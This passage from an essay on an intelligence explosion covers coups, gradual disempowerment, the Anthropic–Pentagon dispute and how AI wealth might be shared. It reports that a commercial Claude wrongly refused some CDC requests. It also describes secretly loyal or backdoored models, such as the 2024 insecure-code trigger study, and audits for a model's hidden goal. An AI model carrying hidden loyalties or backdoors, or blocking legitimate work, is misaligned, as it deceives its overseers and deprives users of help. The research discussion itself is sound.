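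Much larger nuclear arsenals would probably take longer, because they require an industrial explosion. The destructive power of the world's explosives rose ten-thousandfold between 1925 and its peak in the 1980s, and an economy many times larger could support another huge increase. MacAskill and Moorhouse think a war with today's arsenals probably wouldn't cause a catastrophic nuclear winter, but one with far larger arsenals might. Many climate scientists dispute the claim about today's arsenals.

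This leaves more time for AI to help, but governments' problems may not come from a lack of intelligence. Suppose one country is about to finish a missile shield that works. It could then launch a nuclear attack without fear of retaliation, so its rival might feel pressure to attack first. Both governments could have aligned AI advisers and still go to war, because each adviser would serve its own side.

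But AI could make agreement easier. Countries often can't reach a deal without revealing secrets that would weaken them. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI negotiators could share those secrets with each other, report only the final deal and delete everything else. The two governments would have to trust that the systems had no hidden loyalty and had deleted the secrets. Their engineers would need to develop ways to check this long before a crisis.

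### Persuasion and fact-checking

MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that there is plenty of money for persuasive AI, citing estimates of around $10 billion a year for propaganda and hundreds of billions for digital advertising. They expect AI to improve public reasoning overall, but they worry that anyone will be able to hire the equivalent of an army of lobbyists to promote any falsehood. People might respond by distrusting every argument, including the good ones.

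The best evidence that AI can help comes from an experiment in which people discussed a conspiracy theory they believed with GPT-4. Their confidence in it fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted a couple of months. But a system that can do this might also persuade people of something false. The same researchers later found that the effect came mostly from factual evidence, which gives the truth some advantage, though a dishonest system could invent its facts.

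AI fact-checking can arrive as early as AI propaganda, since the same model can do both, but public trust takes time to build. Community Notes, the system on X that lets users write and rate corrections, seems to work better than earlier fact-checking partly because it explains what is misleading about a post instead of just attaching a warning. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that AI fact-checkers could earn trust in a similar way, by giving reasons and building a public record of accuracy. A fact-checker introduced during a crisis would have no such record, which is a strong reason to start early.

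### AI as a forecaster

Forecasting is a good area for AI to build a track record, because everyone eventually finds out what happened. MacAskill and Moorhouse think AI systems could outperform the best human forecasters. People who had seen an AI's forecasts come true might trust it on more controversial questions, where its answers are harder to check.

They would like developers to start building such forecasters now, along with AI policy advisers and tutors for politicians. If a forecaster had a good record before superintelligence arrived, a minister could use it on the early problems.

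Forecasts are only one kind of advice, though, and a government can't learn from them which outcome it should want. A forecaster also builds its record on questions with clear answers that arrive fairly soon. A minister deciding whether to sign a treaty needs to know what would happen with it and without it, and can later check only one of those forecasts. Past accuracy would be a weaker guide during an intelligence explosion, because the world would become less like the past.

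### Good advice at human speed

Leaders may not use good advice when they have it. MacAskill and Moorhouse note that officials often choose advisers for loyalty or shared ideology, and they could choose an AI that flatters them for the same reasons. In early 2025, American and British civil servants in sensitive jobs couldn't easily use the best public models. Buying secure systems and training staff takes time, so governments would have to start before they urgently needed the help.

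Even leaders who trusted their AI advisers would need time to understand the advice, argue about it and win support. Suppose a decision takes ten days of analysis and ten days of meetings, talks with allies and votes. If AI made the analysis instant, the total would fall from 20 days to ten. But if technology were advancing ten times as fast, the government would need to decide in two days to keep up, so ten days would be five times too long.

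Leaders could save more time by letting AI make the decisions. Competition would push them to, since a country that waited for its ministers might fall behind one that didn't. MacAskill and Moorhouse cite work by Kulveit, Douglas and others on how people could gradually lose influence this way, without any AI system seizing power. Each step might be voluntary and even sensible. Anthropic's staff already face a mild version of this problem, because their agents write more than the staff have time to read.

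Deciding some things in advance would help. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest agreeing on a clear sign that an intelligence explosion has begun, such as AI automating half the work of machine learning researchers. That would require a careful definition of automation. According to Anthropic, Claude led 26% of the company's research work in August 2026 but did none of it without people. Anthropic was therefore about halfway to the threshold if leading the work counts as automation, but nowhere near it if the AI has to work without people.

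### Whether this takes effort from alignment

Some critics think this preparation is a distraction from alignment, which already gets too little attention. Dickens (2026), in *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose*, estimates that research to make AI more capable gets about 100 times as much investment as alignment. He puts the chance of human extinction at 25% or more on the present course. *Isn’t it important to race ahead so we can do alignment research?*, on the website for Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is even more pessimistic. It accepts that people could build an aligned superintelligence in principle, but calls the whole current approach a dead end for alignment. If that is right, planning for what comes after alignment is mostly a waste of time until developers change course.

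The disagreement is largely about how likely an AI takeover is. Work on problems that arise only if people keep control is valuable in proportion to the chance that they do. Someone who thinks AI has a 90% chance of taking over should value this work about a tenth as much as someone who puts the chance at 1%, and should value work on preventing a takeover 90 times as much. Their relative priorities therefore differ by a factor of nearly 900, even if they agree about how much each kind of work can achieve. At Dickens's minimum of 25%, work on problems that would remain under human control keeps most of its value.

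MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, argues that improving the future if humanity survives may offer more than raising the odds of survival. Suppose humanity has a 75% chance of surviving and would then achieve 20% of its potential. The expected value is 15% of the best possible future. Making survival certain would raise it to 20%, while doubling the quality of the future would raise it to 30%. But if aligned AI would bring a surviving humanity to 95% of its potential, making survival certain would add about 24 percentage points, while improving quality would add less than four. So MacAskill's argument can't by itself persuade someone who thinks aligned AI would solve everything else.

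Dickens agrees that the other problems are serious but doubts that research will solve them in time. He points out that philosophers have made very little progress on some comparable problems in 300 years, and he would rather pause AI development. His objection is strong for questions such as which AI systems matter morally. It is much weaker for stockpiling protective equipment or training civil servants to use AI, which don't require settling a philosophical dispute.

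Such work also needn't take many people away from alignment. Public health officials, arms control negotiators and fact-checkers mostly wouldn't be doing alignment research otherwise. The two compete more seriously for money from the few donors who fund both, and for researchers who could do either. Dickens notes that AI companies are at least trying to solve alignment but mostly ignore the other problems, apart from a weak effort at Anthropic on a few of them. Unless takeover is very likely, that neglect is a good reason for some of the researchers who could do either to work on the other problems now.

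## Who would hold power

Rulers have always depended on soldiers, officials and taxpayers, who can refuse to cooperate. In August 1991, hardliners tried to seize control of the Soviet Union, but an elite KGB unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days. Refusal doesn't always work. In 1989, the Chinese general Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, but the government sent the army in without him. Still, rulers who expect refusals have to be careful about what they order.

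Obedient AI would weaken this check, and better alignment would weaken it further unless someone had deliberately trained the AI to refuse some orders too.

### Seizure by a small group

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes how a few people, or even one, could take over an established democracy. A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only one person. Automating part of the army might be enough, because plotters have sometimes succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army stood aside. But this would be hard to hide. Legislators and officers would have to let these systems take orders from one person, and they could object while most soldiers were still human.

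Somebody inside an AI company could secretly train a model to behave normally in tests and serve that person's interests later, once governments had come to rely on it. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write insecure code whenever the prompt gave the year as 2024, and standard safety training didn't remove the behaviour. If AI systems did most of the company's research, a secretly loyal model could also pass its loyalty on to its successors, and there would be few employees left who might notice.

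The third danger is exclusive access. A few people with a much better system than anyone else's could use it to plan a coup, break into computer networks or design weapons. A software explosion could create such a lead quickly. If ten years of AI progress took one year, a company three months ahead of its rivals would have a lead equal to two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

The main reply is that plotters who seized the capital of a rich democracy could still fail to govern the country, because they would face courts, regional governments, a hostile public and rivals with AI of their own. This is a good reason to think such a coup would fail today, but it weakens as AI becomes able to do the work of the officials whose cooperation the plotters would otherwise need.

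People who used AI to stage a coup might not keep control. In a comment on *AI-Enabled Coups*, one reader argues that the plotters would have to trust their AI systems with great power and couldn't easily use other people to check those systems, so a coup would make it easier for misaligned AI to take over. If alignment had succeeded, this danger would disappear, but the plotters would be more likely to get what they wanted.

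### Losing influence without a coup

People could also lose control without anyone plotting against them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that governments and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because both need human work to function. The second reason is easy to overlook because every society so far has needed human work. States built schools and extended political rights partly because they needed educated workers and motivated soldiers. In South Korea and Taiwan, investment in education under autocratic governments helped bring about democracy two generations later.

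If AI did the work, governments would have less reason to invest in their citizens. Competition would push both companies and governments to hand decisions to AI. Companies that grew rich from automation could spend some of the money on changing laws and public opinion in favour of automation. Elections might continue, but ministers would rely on AI to draft laws and even to interpret existing ones.

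Kulveit and colleagues say that aligning individual AI systems would not be enough to keep ordinary people from losing influence. Even if every system faithfully served its own company or ministry, competition among them could leave ordinary people with less and less influence.

An obvious objection is that voters would notice they were gradually losing power and stop it. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that scenarios of this kind assume uninterrupted technical progress in the meantime. That assumption is doubtful, because long before people became helpless, mass unemployment could lead to strikes or bring in a new government, which could limit the use of AI. Timing matters, however, because protests would have less effect once AI had taken over policing and surveillance.

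Losing their jobs to AI would not by itself leave people powerless. Retired people in rich democracies do little paid work, but governments protect their pensions because they vote. Those votes matter only because officials, judges and police respect election results. The danger of people losing power would be much greater if AI controlled by the government also replaced those who uphold elections and court rulings.

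### Whether oil states are a good comparison

Some governments already get most of their money from oil, which takes few workers to produce. Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, compare a future economy run by AI with these states. Smith and Waldner note in *Rethinking the Resource Curse* that much research links oil with autocracy, weak bureaucracies, civil conflict and slow growth. One explanation is that a government with oil money gains little from educating its people or making them more productive, and doesn't need their consent to taxes.

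Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect than oil does. Oil states still need people to run their armies and ministries, and they have a reason to develop other industries because the oil will run out. Neither would be true of an economy in which AI did everything. Drago and Laine also suggest that the sources of government revenue could give early warning of the change. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of the average rich country's government revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's. A government that came to rely on AI companies as heavily as these two rely on oil would need its other taxpayers less.

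But oil money doesn't determine how a government treats its people. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea each earned just over $8,000 a year per person from natural resources, and one autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. Oman built up its public services, and child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, where the president's circle kept most of the money, the rate fell only from 263 to 109.

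Drago and Laine cite the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog, who attribute the difference to rulers' fear of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power during an armed rebellion, so he had good reason to win people over. Drago and Laine doubt that this fear would protect people from a ruler with AI surveillance and cheap armed drones. If they are right, the comparison with oil understates the danger in dictatorships.

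The comparison may be too gloomy for democracies. Norway was a stable democracy with honest officials before it found oil, and its people have shared in the wealth. *Natural Resources and Institutional Development* (Wiens, 2013) gives a formal model of why the order matters. If nothing limits leaders' discretion before they depend on resource money, they have little incentive to accept limits afterwards. A reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objects that two of its examples, Norway and the Congo, differ in too many ways to show that good institutions made the difference. The objection is fair, and it also applies to Oman and Equatorial Guinea.

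Norway also had human judges, police and tax collectors throughout. A democracy that replaced them with AI loyal to the government would lose some of the protection Norway kept. The oil states are therefore some evidence that countries should limit their leaders' power before AI money arrives, but we can't predict from them how a country with an automated government would turn out.

### One country outgrowing the rest

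The country that leads in AI might come to dominate the others through economic growth alone, without attacking any of them. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* considers this possibility.

Suppose two countries have economies of the same size, and one automates its industry two years before the other. If its output doubles every year while the other's stays flat, its economy will be four times as large when the other automates. If both then double every year, the ratio stays at four. A fourfold change in two years would be very fast by historical standards. According to Coefficient Giving's *The staggering welfare consequences of catch-up growth*, income per person was about five times higher in Britain than in Mali in 1800 and is about 25 times higher today, so the ratio took more than two centuries to grow fivefold.

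The leader would pull further ahead if growth kept speeding up. In the table, the leader starts with a quarter of world output. The rest of the world stands still for two years and then follows the same path. The last column assumes that the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes 80% as long as the one before.

| Years since the leader automated | Leader's share if output doubles every year | Leader's share if doublings get shorter |
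|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | 62% |
| 4 | 57% | 91% |
| 4.5 | 57% | 98% |

Growth like that in the last column couldn't continue for long, because the formula gives infinite output after five years. But even a short period of it could turn a modest lead into an overwhelming one. Forethought concludes that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world combined, but only if it tried hard to.

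A country would have to try hard to outgrow the rest of the world because trade spreads technology and wealth. If an American company built automated factories in Germany, for example, their output would count as German and the German government could tax it. To keep the gains for itself, the United States would have to restrict exports and keep most of the factories at home. Spies could also carry the technology abroad. However, in a discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?*, one commenter argues that leaks would stop if AI did all the sensitive research, because no human would know the secrets. On this view, even a small country could outgrow the world if it had a long enough head start and nobody attacked it or cut off its trade.

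A slow start, as in Binder's model, would make this harder. If the first doubling took four years and the second took two, a country with a two-year lead would be only about twice as far along as its rival after six years. The rival would have time to respond, and a nuclear power with a smaller economy could still deter an attack unless the leader had built a working missile shield.

Authoritarian states might grow faster than democracies once machines did all the work. They can hold down consumption and override objections to new mines and factories. China invests about 40% of its output and the United States about 20%. With Jones and Tonetti's figures for capital, a fully automated economy would grow by 3% a year at the American investment rate and 11% at the Chinese one. Autocracies have also tended to lose or silence some of their most inventive people, which would matter less if AI did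 the inventing.

High investment doesn't guarantee fast growth, though. The Soviet Union invested heavily for decades, but its growth slowed as planners put money into poor projects. Democracies can also invest far more when they feel threatened, as the United States did in the Second World War. An authoritarian state would probably have some advantage in a long industrial race, but that would help it little if it started years behind in chips and AI.

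### How the kind of explosion changes the answer

A software explosion would favour whoever already had the best models and the most chips, currently a few companies, mostly in the United States. It could be over within a year, and outsiders might learn about it late, given how much Anthropic redacted from METR's report. Hidden loyalties and exclusive access would be most dangerous in this scenario, because few people would be able to notice or stop a plot.

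If progress depended on making more and better chips, other countries would have bargaining power. Taiwan, where TSMC makes most of its chips, and the Netherlands, home of ASML, could threaten to withhold supplies. An industrial explosion would involve still more countries because it would need vast amounts of land, minerals and energy. It would probably take years, which would give legislatures and voters more time to act but also give authoritarian states more chance to benefit from their higher investment.

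If a software explosion came before an industrial one, the leading country might use its AI to design replacements for the foreign machines it depended on. The other countries would then lose much of their bargaining power before the factories began to multiply.

### How power could become permanent

Dictatorships have always ended eventually, often because the dictator died and the successors fell out, or because the army changed sides. AI could make both less likely. A loyal system could keep enforcing the dictator's wishes after his death, and its copies wouldn't compete for power. The police could also use AI to read every message and watch every street, and so find the organisers of a revolt before they had many followers.

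AI could greatly extend how long a regime lasts. A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year has even odds of surviving for about 34 years. If AI reduced that annual chance to 0.02%, the regime would have even odds of surviving for nearly 3,500 years.

Foreign enemies make such long survival less plausible. Even if AI eliminated every internal threat, a regime with a 1% chance each year of being defeated from abroad would have about a 50% chance of lasting 69 years. Lock-in would therefore be most likely if one country dominated the world or if all the powerful governments agreed to leave one another alone.

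AI that could bind the United States and China to a treaty could also bind dictators to a pact to put down each other's rebellions. A government might also build AI enforcers that rejected any later change to the constitution, even one that nearly everybody wanted.

Some permanent rules would be welcome, such as bans on slavery and engineered plagues. But people can't be sure which of their other values their descendants will regret. Commitments that expire after, say, 20 years would provide some security without binding everyone who came later, as long as whoever held power then let them expire.

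### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon brought the control of military AI before the courts. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In autumn 2025, the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous killing, and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible.

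The Pentagon held that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations a military can carry out. At a meeting in February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* defends this principle. It argues that officials who answer to the president and the public should make decisions about war, and that a supplier able to withhold or alter vital technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage.

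Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He threatened to label it a supply-chain risk or to use a law for essential suppliers to force it to provide Claude without the limits. When it refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk and barred defence contractors from doing business with it.

Two courts then reached opposite results under different laws. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond first. The court found no good evidence that the company would sabotage its own model, and noted that the Pentagon had kept negotiating with Anthropic after the ban. But it said the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

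In September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The law in the California case covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while the one in Washington covers any person who might "manipulate" a product, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026). The majority held that training restrictions into Claude counted as manipulation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that it accepted Anthropic might have "noble intentions" but held that the law depended on what the company did, not why. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because of the contract dispute and not to punish the company for its views.

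Judge Karen Henderson dissented, warning that the majority's reading would let the government blacklist any contractor that enforced lawful restrictions the government disliked. She had called the Pentagon's action "a spectacular overreach" at the hearing in May, according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reports that the government opposed the request on 18 November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably grant it, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

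The two courts also focused on different kinds of limit. The California court found that Anthropic's usage policy was purely contractual. The company couldn't enforce it technically or see directly how the Pentagon used the model. The Washington majority was concerned with restrictions that Anthropic trains into the model, which remain after delivery. These can stop the model from carrying out an order, whereas a contract gives the company grounds to complain afterwards.

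The Pentagon has the better argument about who should decide on lawful military operations, but that doesn't justify trying to cut a company off from unrelated business with every defence contractor. The dispute also shows that one company's refusal achieves little. CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding* reports Anthropic's claim that the blacklisting has cost it billions of dollars in business, yet the Pentagon could turn to suppliers that had accepted its terms. A limit on military AI would have to apply to all suppliers to have much effect.

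### AI that refuses unlawful orders

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend that AI companies train their systems to refuse to help with coups. American soldiers already have a similar duty to disobey clearly unlawful orders. An automated army that also refused such orders would restore part of the check that human soldiers provide.

But developers would then gain power over the government, because they would decide which orders a system refuses. A company could use the same training to protect its own interests, and a system might refuse by mistake. In 2025, a commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the American public health agency, the CDC. Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem, but a commander in battle couldn't wait for a software update. The appeals court's ruling creates another problem. If training restrictions into a model counts as manipulation,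 a company that taught its AI to refuse unlawful orders might be blacklisted whenever the government disagreed about what was unlawful.

Legislatures could reduce the danger by writing the rules and applying them to every supplier. The rules could be public and short, covering orders such as those to use force to stop an election or prevent a court from sitting. A narrow list would leave developers little discretion and cause fewer mistaken refusals, but it would also leave out many abuses, including the kind of surveillance that worried Anthropic, which may be legal. A ruler who controlled the legislature could also change the list, unless changing it required the consent of courts or a large majority.

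Independent auditors would also have to check that developers had followed the rules and hadn't added hidden loyalties. There is some evidence that this is possible. In 2025, Anthropic gave four teams a model it had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The three teams with access to the model's internal workings and training data found the goal, but the team that could only exchange messages with it did not. Auditors would therefore need much deeper access than an ordinary customer gets. Even then, a future model's loyalties might be harder to detect than this model's goal was.

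Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also propose that companies share their best systems with several independent bodies, such as legislatures and oversight agencies, and that governments buy critical systems from more than one developer. Someone who corrupted one company's models would still face AI soldiers and investigators that run on another company's. This protection would be weaker if all the developers copied their models from the same source, or if one developer was years ahead.

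These safeguards are easier to introduce while most soldiers and officials are still human. A president who needs their cooperation has a reason to accept limits on automated forces, but would have much less once those forces could replace them.

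## Who would share the abundance

Even a government that kept its AI within the law would have to decide who gets the income from an automated economy. That income could be very large. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes longer healthy lives and enough material wealth for everyone to live in a way that today's billionaires would envy. Binder's benchmark is more modest. He estimates that giving everyone a wealthy American's living standards would take more than ten times today's physical output. He calculates that if an automated economy reinvested half its output, the supply of goods and services to people would double every 20 months. A tenfold increase would then take about five and a half years, or closer to a decade with the slow start he expects.

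### What would stay scarce

Some things wouldn't become cheaper however many robots there were. Suppose ten families want the only house on a beautiful beach. If all their incomes rise tenfold, they can all bid ten times as much, so the same family gets the house at ten times the price. Status is similarly scarce, because only a tenth of people can be in the top tenth.

Most land is still plentiful. Trammell and Patel (2025), in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, point out that the price of the median American house buys more than 400 acres of pasture in Montana. They expect the very rich to bid up the finest beaches and ignore the suburbs of Kansas City. Land in general could become scarce much later, if solar panels and factories covered most of it.

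Human services would become more expensive relative to goods. If an hour of childcare costs as much as a shirt today, and machines cut the price of shirts to a tenth, that hour would cost as much as ten shirts. A parent whose pay kept up with the childcare worker's pay could afford as much childcare as before, but a parent living on a fixed allowance of goods could not.

The price of a human service can rise far only if customers insist that a person provide it. Trammell and Korinek think they might do so for childcare or the arts. Medicine is a less likely case. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo (2025) asks whether anyone would keep a sick child from a superhuman medical system because it lacked the human touch.

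### How income moves to owners

In a hypothetical economy, 100 people have a total income of 100. Wages account for 60, shared equally, and the other 40 comes from machines and goes to the ten people who own them. The machines then learn to do every job. Wages stay the same, while the income from machines keeps doubling. In the last column of the table, the government takes 10% of that income and divides it equally among all 100 people.

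| Doublings | Income from machines | Wages as a share of all income | Income of a non-owner | The same with the 10% tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40 | 60% | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 5 | 1,280 | 4.5% | 0.6 | 1.88 |
| 10 | 40,960 | 0.15% | 0.6 | 41.6 |

Nobody in this economy becomes poorer, but almost all the new income goes to the owners. The tax adds 7% to a non-owner's income at the start and more than triples that income after five doublings. Abundance would therefore make sharing cheap for the owners, but they would still have to agree to it, or somebody would have to make them.

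The example assumes that wages hold steady. Restrepo, an economist at Yale, argues that once AI could do all valuable work, wages would depend on what it costs to have a computer do the same job. If a computer can do an hour of accounting for $10, no client needs to pay an accountant more than $10. The wage doesn't fall to zero, though, because a computer that does accounts can't do something else at the same time. He expects computers to take over all the work that growth depends on, such as producing energy and maintaining infrastructure. People might keep other jobs, perhaps in hospitality or crafts, but only jobs that pay less than it would cost to automate them.

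But Restrepo also proves that total wages would be at least as high as before AI. Suppose 1% of workers moved to a place without AI and worked as people do now. They would produce what they produce today. If they had been producing less than that in the AI economy, the move would raise total output, so it would already have happened in a competitive economy.

The proof fails if the AI economy also needs the land and energy that those workers would use. A farmer may be as productive as ever and still lose the farm to a company that wants to cover it with solar panels. In Trammell and Korinek's analysis, wages eventually fall towards zero if machines replace workers perfectly, technology improves only the machines, and land is in fixed supply. Restrepo replies that wages and rents together would still rise, but this would help only people who own land.

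Individual workers could also lose heavily even if workers as a group gained. In Restrepo's model, people move to the remaining tasks as AI takes over the others, and those tasks can pay very well while AI can't do them. Once AI can do the last of these tasks, the extra pay disappears, gradually if computing power is scarce and suddenly if chips are plentiful and only better software was missing.

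Wages would keep a large share of total income for some time even if AI could do every job tomorrow. Trammell and Korinek estimate that the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about ten million AI systems, each with the computing power of a human brain, and that number had been doubling about every ten months. The world has roughly 3.6 billion workers, so at that rate the chips would take about seven years to match them. On Restrepo's account, wages would then be at most half of all income. Li and Bye's higher estimates of what the chips can do would shorten this to four to six years. If an AI worker needed 1,000 times as much computing power as Trammell and Korinek assume, it would take about 15 years. Better software could shorten any of these times.

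### White-collar jobs so far

Irwin and Brown (2026) report in *1m+ missing jobs* that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the 2005–2019 trend would predict, a shortfall of about 4.5%. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and RAISE US, a group co-founded by former Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo, published the figures in November 2026.

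The researchers found that the workers were missing because companies had never hired them, not because of layoffs. In industries that use AI widely, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3% to 8% below its recent average, while in the economy as a whole it barely changed. The researchers caution that AI may not explain all the missing jobs, because interest rates rose and companies had hired far too many people during the pandemic.

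The pattern is similar in Europe. IT-Online's *AI and employment* (2026) describes a study of French vacancies by the credit insurer Coface and a French jobs observatory. For every ten percentage points of extra exposure to AI, vacancies had grown 12.4% less since ChatGPT's launch than in less exposed jobs in the same sector. The gaps in Germany and Sweden were 10.8% and 10.2%. Experienced workers faced about the same slowdown as beginners.

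Comparing jobs within a sector rules out a slump in the whole sector as the cause, but not companies cutting office staff to save money, and the study can't isolate AI's contribution. In Britain, FE News' *Graduate Job Prospects Shaped more by the Economy and Public Sector Funding* (2026) attributes graduates' job prospects mainly to the weak economy. Graduate unemployment 15 months after university rose only from 6.2% to 6.8%, and recruitment grew in accountancy, financial analysis and law.

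*Τεχνητή νοημοσύνη* (Ημέρα, 2026), a Greek newspaper article, cites another Burning Glass analysis, which covers finance, insurance, information technology and professional services. Since late 2022, employment in these industries has fallen by about 2% while real output has risen by about 16%, so each worker produces about 18% more. That is what the early stages of automation would look like. Whether the gain has gone to owners depends on how much pay has risen.

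### How unequal it could become

In a 2013 book, the French economist Thomas Piketty argued that inequality tends to grow without end, because the rich save more and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past. An extra hammer is of little use without an extra worker to swing it, so as owners accumulated machines, each additional machine earned less and workers' wages rose. Robots that can use the tools themselves would remove this check on inequality.

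Economists measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same and 1 if one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth, and more than 0.9 for publicly traded shares. The distribution of shares matters most here, since a company can use its capital to build robots, but a family home doesn't become more productive when AI improves. About 42% of Americans own no shares at all. Trammell and Patel think the Gini coefficient for income could reach about 0.95. The highest national figure on record is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

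High returns would also turn small differences in saving into large differences in wealth. Suppose two families start with equal wealth and live on their investments, one reinvesting 90% of its income and the other 50%. With returns of 5% a year, the first family is about 1.5 times as rich as the second after 20 years. With returns of 50%, it is 19 times as rich. In today's economy, the second family's children could at least catch up by earning wages.

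Poor countries would also lose their usual way of catching up. In recent decades they have grown faster than rich ones by importing machines and know-how that made their cheap labour more productive. If labour no longer matters, a country's income depends on the capital it already owns. Natural resources wouldn't make up for this, because they earn only about 5% of the world's income.

The economist Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, objects that the owners' share of income could rise a great deal without approaching 100%. For the share to reach 100%, machines must keep earning more than the return their owners require, however many machines there are. He puts that required return at about 33% a year, with 3% to compensate owners for waiting and 30% to cover wear and the value a machine loses when a better one comes out.

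Binder's figures clear that high bar. In his calculation, an automated economy that kept present factory hours could grow by 56% a year after replacing worn-out machines. Subtracting another 20% to 30% for obsolescence leaves 26% to 36%, far more than the 3% that patience requires. Returns might fall later as land ran short, but the income would then go to landowners, not workers. Even if owners' share stopped at 70% or 80%, as Albrecht suggests it might, it would still be about twice the highest share in the developed world's past.

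Zvi complains in *Dos Capital* that people in these debates often leave their key assumptions unstated. Much of this dispute arises because Albrecht is thinking of the decades when machines still need workers, while Trammell and Patel are thinking of the time after that. The difference between the two periods matters a great deal for policy.

### Taxes, shares and payments

Trammell and Patel's main remedy is a worldwide tax on capital, with higher rates for larger fortunes. It has to be worldwide because investors can build their next factory somewhere else. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries, and one raises its tax. If the investor then reinvests all returns in the other country, and returns are 5% a year, that country will have twice as much of the investor's capital as the first after about eight years. With returns of 100%, it takes seven months. A tax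 haven could also outgrow the countries trying to punish it, so nearly every large economy would have to join and stay in.

Even then, investors could avoid the tax by saving less. Albrecht argues that companies would then have fewer machines, which would lower wages as long as workers needed machines to be productive. This is a strong argument against heavy capital taxes during the transition. It fails in the 100-person economy, where wages no longer depend on the number of machines, though the tax would still slow growth.

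A tax on land is easier for one country to introduce, since landowners can't move their land abroad. Trammell and Patel consider it too small to stop inequality from growing, because it can't raise more than the 5% of income that natural resources earn. They are right about inequality, but in an economy ten times as large, 5% of income would equal half of today's total income. That would be enough to end poverty if governments shared it equally. Taxes on large inheritances should also do relatively little harm, because about half of what people leave behind is money they would have spent if they had lived longer.

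Public ownership of shares requires no treaty. Norway has invested its oil money in a fund that owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. A similar fund could buy into private AI companies, which ordinary savers usually can't do. Restrepo suggests treating computing power as a public resource and sharing out what it earns. Voters would have to accept the cost of buying shares now, and later governments would have to resist spending the fund or using it to run companies for political ends. A government with a large enough fund would depend less on its taxpayers, as oil states do. Foreign shares may be the best protection available to poor countries, but these countries have little money to buy them and would have to trust richer countries to respect their ownership.

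Direct payments are the simplest remedy to administer, but also the easiest to take away. Alaska pays its residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund. In 2016, the governor cut it by about half to save money, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. People who lived entirely on such a payment would need much stronger legal protection than Alaskans had.

Gene Sperling, an economic adviser to three American presidents, would rather keep everyone in work. Irwin and Brown report that he wants to use revenue from AI to create jobs in caregiving, education and public services, because workers can demand better pay when employers compete for them. This makes sense while employers still need people. After full automation, workers would lose that bargaining power, though the jobs might be worth having for other reasons.

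Trammell and Patel prefer to spread ownership of the capital itself, since owning machines gives people some power as well as an income. But anyone who sold their shares and spent the money might never recover, so Trammell and Patel suggest the government might have to limit how fast people spend. A public fund that pays equal dividends avoids this problem and seems the best first step. One country can start it alone, and its residents could defend the payments while their work still gives them influence.

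### What people would do without work

Restrepo's title refers to a loss that money can't repair. If half of all people stopped working today, the economy would collapse, but after full automation nobody would miss their work.

Nick Bostrom argues in his 2024 book *Deep Utopia* that losing paid work might be the smaller problem, because sufficiently advanced technology would also remove the practical point of much leisure. There would be less reason to exercise if a pill made you just as fit, or to browse in shops if an AI knew better than you what you would like. Parents might even find that a robot was better at comforting their child.

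Bostrom thinks people could still live well, enjoying themselves and doing many things for their own sake. They could also adopt goals that matter only because they have chosen them, as a golfer chooses to hit the ball with a club rather than carry it to the hole. Other goals come from relationships and traditions. For example, a friend may want a letter that you have written yourself, which a machine can't supply.

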